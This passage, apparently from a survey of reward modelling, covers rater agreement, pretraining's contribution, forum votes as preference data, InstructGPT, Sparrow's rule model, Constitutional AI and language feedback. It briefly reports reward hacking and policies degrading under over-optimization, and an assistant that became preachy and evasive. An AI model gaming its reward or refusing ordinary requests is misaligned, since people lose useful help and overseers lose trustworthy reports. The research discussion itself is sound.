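Their figures on agreement support the suspicion that raters and researchers were judging different things. Two of the researchers picked the same option out of four about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 25%. A researcher and a hired rater agreed only about 40% of the time. (The paper gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for Reddit summaries in its text, but 44% and 38% in a table.)

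More labels wouldn't have solved this problem. Random disagreements among raters tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but if raters share a shortcut, the reward model only learns that shortcut more precisely. For a reward model built on GPT-2, 60,000 labels were enough to learn how raters chose, including their bad habits. The team concluded that data quality was the limiting factor.

They blamed part of it on collecting labels during training. By the time they noticed that a rater was doing poor work, they had already trained the reward model on some of that person's answers. They planned to collect future labels in large batches between training runs. They also suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary, since two people who disagree about which problem is most important may still agree that both problems are real. This is close to the 2018 agenda's proposal for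 feedback in words.

Better labelling can still make a clear difference to a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested this by having the same annotators label three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, then using each set to improve the same reward model. The model's score rose by 3.2 points when annotators had detailed guidance about each comparison and could use search engines and strong language models, and by 1.1 points when they had only the guidance.

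### Better labels and larger models

A year later, much of the same OpenAI group tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They used GPT-3-style models, the successors to GPT-2, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights. They concentrated on Reddit posts because their raters judged copying a post's opening sentences to be a poor way to summarize it. The group collected 64,832 comparisons between two summaries, only slightly more than the 60,000 labels of the year before.

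The researchers mainly changed how they managed the raters. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and collected labels in batches. Raters then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because random guesses agree half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. A rough correction is to rescale agreement so that guessing scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%. On this scale, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects when judging Reddit summaries (48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020), so the task was about as ambiguous as before. Agreement between raters and researchers rose from somewhere between 17% and 28% to 54%, so the raters now judged summaries much as the researchers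 did.

The team first fine-tuned each pretrained model on human-written summaries, then initialized both the reward model and the policy from the result. They kept the KL penalty. They also used a separate network for PPO's value function, which predicts future reward, because sharing weights between it and the policy could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

The comparison with human-written summaries was more meaningful this time. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-weight model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from human-written summaries. The 6.7-billion-weight model did even better, and raters still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after Stiennon and colleagues corrected for the summaries' greater length.

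The models also worked on news articles, though neither the summary-writing nor the comparison stage had included any. The larger summary-writing model produced news summaries almost as good as those from a model of the same size trained on news summaries. The larger reward model agreed with raters on 66.5% of news comparisons, about as often as raters agreed with one another (66.9%). A reward model that had learned only surface features of good Reddit summaries would be unlikely to do this well. Pretraining on varied text is a plausible reason for the transfer, although clean labels may have contributed.

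The reward models were also sensitive to who did what in a summary. When the team swapped people's roles, the larger model scored the original above the altered version 97.2% of the time, and the smaller one 92.9%. However, the larger model was biased towards longer summaries. When a rater improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the shorter version higher in 62.6% of cases, whereas human judges preferred it in 76.4%.

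Stiennon and colleagues then trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion weights, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. Across the full ranges tested, accuracy rose by about 3% over three doublings of the data and about 11% over a little more than six doublings of model size. Doubling the data also takes a lot of human time, since the training set had already required thousands of hours of labelling, whereas using a larger pretrained model takes more computing.

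Comparisons were still important. The team also tested whether the probability that a supervised model gives to a summary could measure its quality. On summaries written by the policies trained with feedback, this measure agreed with raters no more than half the time, and larger models didn't reliably do better. The reward models agreed with raters 62% of the time, but optimizing a policy too hard against its reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

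### Did pretraining cause the improvement?

Neither OpenAI paper directly tests how much pretraining contributed to its reward models. Every reward model in both papers started from pretrained weights, and neither paper trained an identical network from random weights on the same comparisons. Larger models did better, but they had also learned more from their pretraining text, so that result doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of pretraining. No published experiment appears to make the comparison cleanly for text. The claim that pretraining improved these reward models is therefore an inference, though a strong one. The best evidence for it is still that GPT did much worse on ordinary language tasks without pretraining.

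*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), which appeared in the same month as the work on GPT-2, came closest to a direct test. It trained reward models on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, using several networks to turn the text into numbers. The rewards' correlation with human ratings was 0.505 with BERT and 0.318 with a network that had not been pretrained as a language model. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, reached 0.29 at best.

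The gap is large, but it can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because the networks also differed in design and size. The weaker one had some pretraining too, in the form of word vectors learned from a large body of text, while the team kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top. In a second design, a fixed formula computed the reward from how similar the summary's sentences were to the article's and to each other, and BERT did worse than its rivals (0.325 against 0.396 for the best). Pretraining helped a lot only when the reward model could use BERT's features freely.

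Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models on the same preference data. Replacing the most popular starting model with the best one of similar size improved the score on a standard test by 3% to 14%. Because the preference data was the same, the gain must come from what the models had learned beforehand or from differences in their design.

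Most of the 40 models had already been trained further as chatbots, so it is hard to tell how much pretraining itself contributed. Ahrabian and colleagues examined this separately in one family of models. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, which had only been pretrained, scored 72.9, while one built on the same model after supervised training on examples of good answers scored 84.2. Nearly all of the difference came from safety questions, difficult chat questions and reasoning. On ordinary chat comparisons, the reward model built on the purely pretrained version already scored 93.9. Supervised training doesn't always matter so much. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, reported similar reward models from plain GPT-3 and from a supervised version.

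Another approach is to leave the pretrained network unchanged and test whether its activations already separate good answers from bad ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) trained a linear probe for this, a single layer much like the one added to GPT-2. The probe picked the answer that people preferred about 60% of the time on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and more than 75% of the time on another dataset, Nectar. Probes on models that had only been pretrained did about as well as probes on models that had also gone through preference training.

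An accuracy of 60% is modest, but human annotators agree only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports 61.5% on the same dataset with a network that passes its input through the same layers several times. Galatolo and Beloucif also ruled out that the models had memorised the labels by testing Llama 2 on Nectar, a dataset released four months after the model. The probe still reached 78.3%.

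These results fit the idea that pretraining supplies the features and labels only select among them. They would be more convincing if the same probe had also been run on a network with random weights. Even random activations contain some information about a text, such as its length, and people's preferences often depend on length.

At least one team has included such a control outside language. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) compared reward models built on an agent trained by imitation with reward models that had a random encoder. The pretrained version was more accurate at every number of comparisons, and could pass 90% with about 100 comparisons when it worked from images. The paper's term "random projections" suggests that the random encoder stayed fixed. If so, it is a weak baseline, because a network trained from scratch could have adapted. Still, the pretrained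 version's advantage is the effect that Ziegler's team had assumed for text.

Researchers have tested pretraining's role in the policy more directly, by starting reinforcement learning at different points during pretraining. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) did this with a one-billion-weight model on school mathematics problems. After four billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from about 2% to about 18%. Between four and ten billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. A good predictor of success was whether the base model could find the right answer within several attempts. The formula for the optimal policy predicts this, since a reward can't do much for answers that the base model hardly ever gives.

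*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends this to many combinations of model size and pretraining data. Models pretrained on more tokens gained more from each increase in reinforcement learning (rank correlation 0.84). In the fitted formula, the amount of pretraining text mattered about twice as much as model size.

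## Forum votes as ready-made preference data

The summarization models of 2020 were pretrained on existing text, but people had to make new comparisons to train them, which took thousands of hours. Most existing prose and video lacks annotations that could serve as reward labels, as the 2018 agenda had noted. Question-and-answer websites are an exception. On Stack Exchange, a network of more than 170 such sites, several people often answer the same question and readers vote on the answers. The record therefore already contains a prompt, competing responses and a judgment about which is better, so researchers don't have to pay for labels.

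### Votes and edits as comparisons

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tried to use such records in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They added a stage, which they called preference-model pretraining, between ordinary pretraining and training on collected comparisons. Jan Leike and David Krueger, the 2018 agenda's first two authors, commented on the draft.

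Most of the data came from Stack Exchange. Each answer got a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted it. The team then paired answers with different scores, which produced 5.8 million pairs. Without the acceptance point, an answer with 7 upvotes scores 3, while answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7 and so can't be paired with each other.

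Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit. Each pair contains two threads that are identical except for the last comment, and the thread whose last comment has more upvotes counts as better. The remaining 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, which nobody votes on. Its edit history shows when an editor reverted suspected vandalism, so the restored text counts as better than the vandalised version.

Askell and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without the extra stage on seven tasks, including judging summaries, picking the sensible continuation of a story and several kinds of ethical judgment. With only 500 comparisons per task, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion weights, but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons, it still helped large models, but less.

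The base models' pretraining data already included Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, so the main new information was the votes and reverts. A control experiment supports this: when the team continued next-token prediction on only the better text from each pair, the results were about the same as without the extra stage.

The votes didn't work well alone either. Training on the comparisons without next-token prediction helped when the final task had very few examples, but hurt when it had more. Only combining the two losses helped consistently. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained only on votes learns trivial features, such as the length of a text or how often certain words occur, and that keeping next-token prediction in the training prevents this.

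### Good-or-bad labels instead of rankings

Askell and colleagues got better results from vote data by turning each pair of answers into two comparisons than by training the reward model to score the answer with more votes above the other. If answer A got more votes than answer B, the model had to score A with the label "GOOD" above A with the label "BAD", and B with the label "BAD" above B with the label "GOOD". Each comparison changes only the label, so the model never has to put A and B on a common scale.

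This version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average after fine-tuning on 500 comparisons, and 2 points more accurate after 5,000. The result surprised some of the authors, since the final task is also a ranking. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns the forum's ranking in detail and then has to unlearn it when the new task's ranking differs.

They checked this with a toy problem in which a model had to learn an arbitrary order of symbols, like the alphabet. The model first trained on either a scrambled version of the order or a coarse division of the symbols into a good half and a bad half. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples the model then needed to learn the correct one. The coarse division worked better than a very scrambled order but worse than a slightly scrambled one.

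Training first on a detailed ranking should therefore work better when forum users' preferences are close to those needed for the final task. In the real experiments, good-or-bad labels worked better, which suggests that forum users rank answers rather differently from people judging summaries or ethical questions.

### Which forum to use

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, returned to the idea in *WorldPM* with better base models and asked whether reward models keep improving as the number of votes grows. They sampled pairs of replies with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), counting the asker's acceptance as one more upvote. They describe their approach as the binary one from 2021, but their loss compares two answers directly, which Askell and colleagues called ranking.

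The team first trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table below shows the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the better answer higher. Random guessing would get about 50%. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The known-answer tests cover subjects like mathematics and coding, and the last three rows are mixed collections.

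| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Quora | Reddit | ArmoRM (conventional preference data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Known answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange votes produced a far better reward model than votes from the other forums, and on average that model came within a point of ArmoRM, an established open reward model. Pairs that differed by only one or two votes produced nearly as good a model as pairs that differed by 11 or more.

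The mathematics column is the most informative. Votes on mathematical answers can't directly teach a model how to give good advice or when to refuse a dangerous request, yet the model did as well as one trained on votes from the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences transfer across subjects. Another explanation is that the base model already represented something like the general quality of an answer, and votes on any subject were enough to connect the score to it. Both explanations could be true, but only the second explains how the model can judge material the votes never covered.

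### Fifteen million pairs

For the main experiment, the team collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, roughly 230 times as many as in OpenAI's 2020 summarization dataset. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked the loss on three types of test.

Some tests pair a sound answer with one that contains a planted factual error, or that reads well but misses the question. Training on more votes steadily lowered the loss on these tests for reward models of every size. The models became better at telling sound answers from flawed ones, which should reduce reward hacking.

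On questions with known answers, the effect depended on model size. The smallest model didn't improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-weight model improved slightly on two, one for simple programming and one for following instructions, but got worse on harder ones, such as graduate-level science questions. Only the largest model improved on all six. Its training loss also dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and interpret it as the model learning a more general representation of preferences. The drop happened in a single run, so it could also be a quirk of the data or the optimiser.

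On subjective preferences, the loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. The team used choices by Chatbot Arena users, ratings by trained annotators in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and labels from GPT-4. On all three, more votes brought no lasting improvement, and the largest model was no better than the middle one.

### Does style explain the subjective result?

Wang and colleagues blame style, particularly length. Longer answers tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange, and early in training the model relied too heavily on length. It picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. With more data, its accuracy rose on pairs where the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same on the others, so the model became less dependent on length. If Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 favour long, heavily formatted answers, this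 improvement would lower the model's score on their judgments.

An experiment with chatbot answers supports this account. Reward models picked the best of 256 answers to each question, and language models judged the picks. On Arena Hard, which tells the judge to value concise answers, results improved until the reward models had trained on about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which asks only for the best output from a human perspective, the largest model's results peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

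The team also corrected for style. They added the differences in length and formatting to the reward model's score, with weights fitted to each test set, so that a model would no longer be penalized for ignoring style. The largest model then did better than the middle one, except on GPT-4's labels. Style therefore explains much of why size had seemed not to matter.

It doesn't explain why more votes failed to help. Even after the correction, the loss didn't fall with more training data, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason an open question. The HelpSteer2 results are particularly hard to reconcile with their account. They show no upward trend, and the correction barely changed them, so style can't have been masking much improvement.

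A simpler explanation is that a model trained on votes learns the taste of the people who cast them. Chatbot Arena choices are more predictable than the results from forum votes suggest. The largest WorldPM model, fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons, predicted 68.3% of these choices, while the main 8-billion-weight model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* predicted 77.3%. The Skywork model learned from a mixture of public preference data, some of which may resemble the test.

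Its advantage didn't carry over to a different set of subjective questions. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on everyday requests, and all of them, including the one from Skywork, scored between 60.0% and 68.7%. The same seven scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on an earlier test of mostly correctness-oriented tasks.

Votes can be very predictable within one community. *PrefPalette* (2025) modelled Reddit votes separately for each forum and reached accuracies above 91% on r/AskHistorians and r/confession, which have well-established norms. This gives no reason to expect that more votes from programmers and mathematicians would show which of two poems a stranger likes better.

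### Fine-tuning after training on votes

A reward model trained on votes is a starting point for training on better comparisons. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on three existing datasets, with and without first training them on votes. The abstract reports gains above 5% on many tests. These are relative gains, so a rise from 70.5 to 78.8 counts as 11.7%. The table shows the largest model's average gains in percentage points, calculated from the paper's style-corrected scores.

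| Type of test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Flawed answers | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective preference | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The votes helped most when comparisons were scarce, as in 2021, and helped little with 800,000 comparisons. On questions with known answers, the model with votes and 7,000 comparisons averaged 74.9, against 72.2 for the model with 100,000 comparisons and no votes. The votes don't account for the whole gap, because the two datasets also differ in quality: human annotators labelled the 7,000 comparisons, and a language model labelled the 100,000.

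The votes still helped when the team trained a policy. The team fit two reward models to its own preference data, starting one of them from WorldPM, and trained a 32-billion-weight model against each. The WorldPM version raised the policy's score on Alibaba's internal coding test from 56.6 to 64.5, and on creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1. The writing result is a little surprising because the earlier subjective scores were flat, though the judge was again a language model.

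### Existing judgments and curation

Ready-made judgments are also available outside Stack Exchange. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted many millions of preference pairs, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* drew on more than 40 public sources. In an experiment with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a reward model no better than one trained on the small, carefully checked starting set. Adding curated pairs did improve the model, and about 290,000 of them were enough for a model with 8 billion weights to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

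This does not necessarily contradict WorldPM, because the data were different. Skywork's team kept the originally human-labelled pairs for a separate, closely supervised stage, so the large unchecked pool mostly contained labels from language models. They also trained on this pool after the model had learned from better labels, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on votes first and on better labels afterwards.

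Stack Exchange's moderators also remove answers with little substance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which an existing reward model agreed with the votes, the average score across the five tests rose by 9.4 points for Quora but only 0.8 for Stack Exchange.

They nevertheless advise against such filtering. A model trained on the discarded pairs scored as low as 15.8% on RewardBench, but reversing its answers would have given 84.2%, about as good as a model trained on the pairs that passed. They conclude that filtering replaces the forum's preferences with the reward model's, and that the disagreements are human preferences rather than noise.

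The first conclusion is right, but the experiment can't establish the second. If the votes were random, the reward model would still agree with about half of them. Training on that half would produce a copy of the reward model, and training on the rest would produce a model with the opposite preferences. The good results from filtered Quora data may therefore be weak evidence about the quality of Quora's votes.

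*Skywork-Reward-V2* took the opposite view of disagreements and found that swapping the labels of discarded pairs improved its models at every stage. The result is more convincing because human labels guided the filter that discarded those pairs, but the team didn't check the swapped pairs by hand and warns that some may be wrong.

Other records of human decisions need similar care. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on feedback from real conversations between people and chatbots, and matched or beat conventional reward models without any annotated pairs. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) used software maintainers' decisions to accept or reject 11,452 proposed code changes. These decisions depend on the maintainers' priorities and timing as well as the quality of the change. In one mathematics project, maintainers had accepted 94% of the proposals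 in the data, which left so few rejections that the full model was unstable. Votes also depend on more than quality, since an early answer has more time to collect them.

### Reward-model pretraining without votes

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, did without existing judgments in the extra stage. Their method, POLAR, starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Rearranged, it gives

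r(y) = β log(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β log Z,

where π* is the optimal policy and ρ the policy at the start of training. Apart from a constant, the reward measures how much more likely the optimal policy is than the starting policy to write a given text. Dou and colleagues therefore trained reward models to tell policies apart.

In the first stage of training, 184 language models and training checkpoints were used to continue the beginnings of texts from a pretraining corpus. For each beginning, one model wrote two continuations and another wrote one. The reward model was given one of the first model's continuations as a reference and trained to score that model's other continuation above the second model's. This stage required no human judgment of which continuation was better. The second stage used 150,000 examples in which people had ranked three answers. The best answer served as the reference,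 and the reward model was trained to score the second-best above the worst.

The extra stage saves labels but needs a lot of computing. For the 7-billion-weight version, the language models generated 3.6 trillion tokens, and training took about 160,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 8 for the human rankings. Nearly all of the cost is in computing, whereas in the 2018 agenda's footnote on annotating films it was all in human labour.

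The team tested the reward models by using each to train a policy that started with an average score of 56.5 across 20 benchmarks. An ordinary reward model fitted to the same human rankings raised the score to 59.7. Adding a reference answer raised it to 60.8, and adding the extra stage raised it to 63.2, so the stage accounts for about 2.4 points of the 6.7-point gain. The stage made much less difference when the reward models only had to predict human preferences, so tests of that kind can miss differences that matter in training.

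With WorldPM's largest model as the reward model, the same policy reached 60.5. Only POLAR had a reference answer to compare with, so this doesn't show that learning to tell policies apart is better preparation than learning from votes. A POLAR-style model with references but no extra stage had already matched WorldPM. Needing references also limits POLAR in practice, because a person or a strong language model has to supply a good answer to each training prompt.

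*GRAM-R²* (2025) also uses unlabelled data to train reward models, but has a model label the data and then learn from its own labels. Both methods still depend partly on human judgment because they also learn from labelled preferences.

### What votes add to a base model

None of these teams started from random weights when training a reward model on votes. POLAR's reward models also began as pretrained language models, from the InternLM2.5 series. We can therefore only infer whether votes would work without a base model, but the evidence suggests that they would work badly. Votes helped the small models of 2021 only a little, and in 2025 the smallest model learned nothing useful about correctness from 15 million pairs. Training on votes without next-token prediction transferred poorly even when the network had already been pretrained on text.

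Votes also provide far fewer training targets than next-token prediction. The 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens of text, and next-token prediction would get a target from nearly every one. The votes supply one target per pair, or about one for every 2,000 tokens. With targets this sparse, a network starting from random weights would probably learn to judge by length long before it learned to judge content.

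A good base model, though, may need no votes to recognise some differences in quality. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of single-layer probe as Galatolo and Beloucif, but on a model for images and text. The probe had only a few thousand parameters and learned to score web captions above deliberately altered copies. The team used labelled data only to choose which activations to read. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, the probe matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks. However, two probes trained on different halves of the captions tied on one benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting invented details, so the choice of pairs still affects what the reward model rewards.

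Like other preference labels, votes mainly select among differences that the base model can already detect, and they reduce the number of comparisons needed afterwards. The reduction is largest for questions with right answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers increasingly check answers to these questions automatically, such as by running the code or comparing the result with a known solution. Reward models remain hardest to replace in matters of taste, where Stack Exchange votes helped least.

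## Written instructions, rules and principles as the source of reward

People can vote for a forum answer without explaining what was good about it. The 2018 agenda proposed using language both to tell the reward model which task it was judging and to let people give feedback in their own terms. Researchers tried both between 2022 and 2026. They also found that a language model could compare two answers against a written principle, so nobody had to label the pair.

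### One reward model for many instructions

The agenda's simplest proposal was a reward that depends on both a written instruction and behaviour. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built such a reward for general use in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Jan Leike was by then one of the team's leaders, and the team took its definition of alignment from the agenda.

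The reward models of 2019 and 2020 each scored one kind of text, whereas InstructGPT's scores a response to any prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who asked for stories, ideas, rewrites and answers to questions.

Training had three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 other prompts. Each ranking contained 6 to 36 pairs, so this stage produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The team used them to train a reward model with 6 billion weights. In the last stage, the team trained the policy against the reward model on 31,000 prompts without labels, using PPO and a KL penalty.

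Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had about the same preferences. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples of how to follow instructions.

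The supervised stage and reinforcement learning together took 1.8% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3, not counting the labelling or the smaller experiments. The supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), reinforcement learning took 60, and pretraining took 3,640.

The method needed so little training because GPT-3 could already read instructions, though it did not reliably treat them as requests. When the team asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story ideas, also in French, which is a reasonable way to continue a web page of writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English.

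Public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions were a poor substitute for the contractors' work. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two of these collections, using about a million examples from each, and raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Such collections consist largely of tasks that a program can mark, like classification and short answers, but these tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

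Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some reading and translation tests. Mixing in more next-token prediction on pretraining text reversed most of the decline and worked better than a stronger KL penalty, much as it had helped reward models trained on forum votes.

### A reward model that reads the rule

A ranking shows which answer a rater preferred, but not why. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind team asked raters about one written rule at a time. Its chatbot, Sparrow, had 23 rules, including one that banned financial advice but allowed general questions about investment. Raters tried to talk Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, then recorded whether it did.

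The team trained a rule model on these records. It takes a dialogue and a rule and returns the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. This is the agenda's conditional reward with a rule in place of an instruction. The rule model doesn't need a new output layer, because the team put the dialogue and the rule into a written question and trained Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion weights, to continue the text with "Yes" or "No".

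Glaese and colleagues compared the rule model with an ordinary classifier that reads only the dialogue and predicts whether Sparrow broke any rule. They measured the probability that each model scores a random dialogue with a violation above a random one without. With about 380 training dialogues, the rule model reached 0.85 and the classifier 0.77. With half as many, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule model did better with half the data than the classifier with all of it.

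The written rule may not explain all of the rule model's advantage. The rule model learned which rule Sparrow had broken, while the classifier learned only whether it had broken one, and the classifier also had a new output layer to train. The test also used new dialogues but no new rules. Specific rules also helped human raters agree. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had said anything harmful.

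To choose among several candidate answers, the team combined the rule model with a conventional reward model:

score = sigmoid(p − p̄) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n),

where p is the answer's preference score, p̄ the average preference score, and qᵢ the probability that the answer follows rule i. The second factor is a geometric mean, which dilutes each rule. Suppose an answer certainly follows 22 rules but has only a 10% chance of following the last. Its rule factor is 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.90. An average answer that follows every rule scores 0.5, so the offending answer wins if its preference factor is above 0.55. Raters would only have to like it very slightly more.

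When people tried to make the finished Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in only 8% of conversations. But the training didn't help with the rules on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. The team had collected less data for these rules, partly to protect the raters, and Sparrow's web searches sometimes turned up convincing support for a bad answer. Pretraining had presumably taught Chinchilla something about what an insult is, but the rule model still needed labelled examples to learn what raters counted as breaking a rule.

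Rules about single conversations also miss patterns that appear only across many conversations. Reinforcement learning raised the bias score from 0.06 to 0.10 on one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means balanced and 1 means always stereotyped.

### A principle in place of a label

Anthropic went further and removed human labels of harm altogether. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a language model made the comparisons, guided by 16 written principles. One comparison works like this:

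1. An assistant model writes two answers to a prompt, for example a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Answer A recommends an app, and answer B declines and explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy.
2. The program picks one of the 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the less harmful answer, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
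3. A second model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the principle and the two answers, labelled (A) and (B), after a few worked examples in the same format. The text breaks off where the letter of the better answer should come.
4. The program looks up the log-probability of each letter. Suppose these are −1.6 for A and −0.4 for B. They correspond to probabilities of 0.20 and 0.67, or 23% and 77% after rescaling to add up to 100%.
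5. The reward model trains on this pair with 77% as its target for B, where it would normally have a person's choice.

The rescaling in step 4 is the Bradley-Terry formula again, since 77% is the sigmoid of −0.4 − (−1.6) = 1.2. The reward model learns to score B about 1.2 above A, matching the gap between the feedback model's log-probabilities. Keeping the percentages worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 100%, probably because they were fairly well calibrated.

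In the main version of this stage, the feedback model had only been pretrained, so its knowledge of harm, ethics and politeness came from existing text and the few worked examples. This is the best evidence so far for the agenda's claim that prose contains a lot of useful information about human intentions, though extracting it takes a large model. On 438 test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harm, pretrained models improved with size, but even at 52 billion weights they scored slightly below reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

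People still contributed a good deal. The team trained the reward model on 182,831 comparisons about harm labelled by a machine and 135,296 about helpfulness labelled by people. People had also written 42,496 of the prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The assistant that drafted the answers had learned from human feedback. It criticised and rewrote its drafts in light of the principles, and the team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers before starting reinforcement learning.

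Raters found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these raters to prefer answers that engaged with the question, while the raters who supplied the older human labels had tended to reward evasive ones.

That mismatch also illustrates that principles are easier to update than human labels. When the instructions to raters change, the old labels go out of date and someone has to collect new ones, but rewriting a principle takes a minute. When too much training made the assistant preachy and it began telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for", the team rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, though nobody measured by how much.

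### Feedback in words

A principle applies to every answer, but the agenda also expressed the hope that people could comment on particular answers. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried this on summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. They wrote critiques of 100 summaries and had InstructGPT produce 20 revisions of each. For each summary, they kept the revision closest in meaning to the critique, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these revisions without using a reward model. Raters preferred the tuned model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, give or take 5 percentage points.

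To use a critique, a model has to find the passage the critique refers to and change it without spoiling the rest. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. The model with 175 billion weights got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the model with 6.7 billion and about 1% for smaller ones. No language model available in 2018 was close to the size at which this began to work.

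The result from 100 critiques did not hold up well in a larger study. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), hired annotators wrote 5,000 critiques, and the tuned model beat human summaries only 31.3% of the time. Part of the drop is because the human summaries were much better than before. But a model tuned with 100 critiques was now worse than the model whose summaries the annotators had criticised. In 2022 the researchers had written the critiques themselves and often said what the summary should include.

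The 2023 data allow an unusually fair comparison between kinds of feedback, because the same annotator critiqued a summary of each post, compared two others and wrote an ideal one. Training on revisions gave a slightly higher win rate than training on the ideal summaries (31.3% compared with 28.9%). A reward model trained on the comparisons did better than either when used to pick the best of 64 summaries, but this takes far more computation per answer. Using both the critiques and the comparisons raised the win rate to 50.8%.

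Scheurer and colleagues also measured how much the critiques improved the revisions. When they told the model to improve a summary without the critique, raters preferred the new version 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% when the model had the critique. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the model had already learned about good summaries.

### Critiques in reinforcement learning

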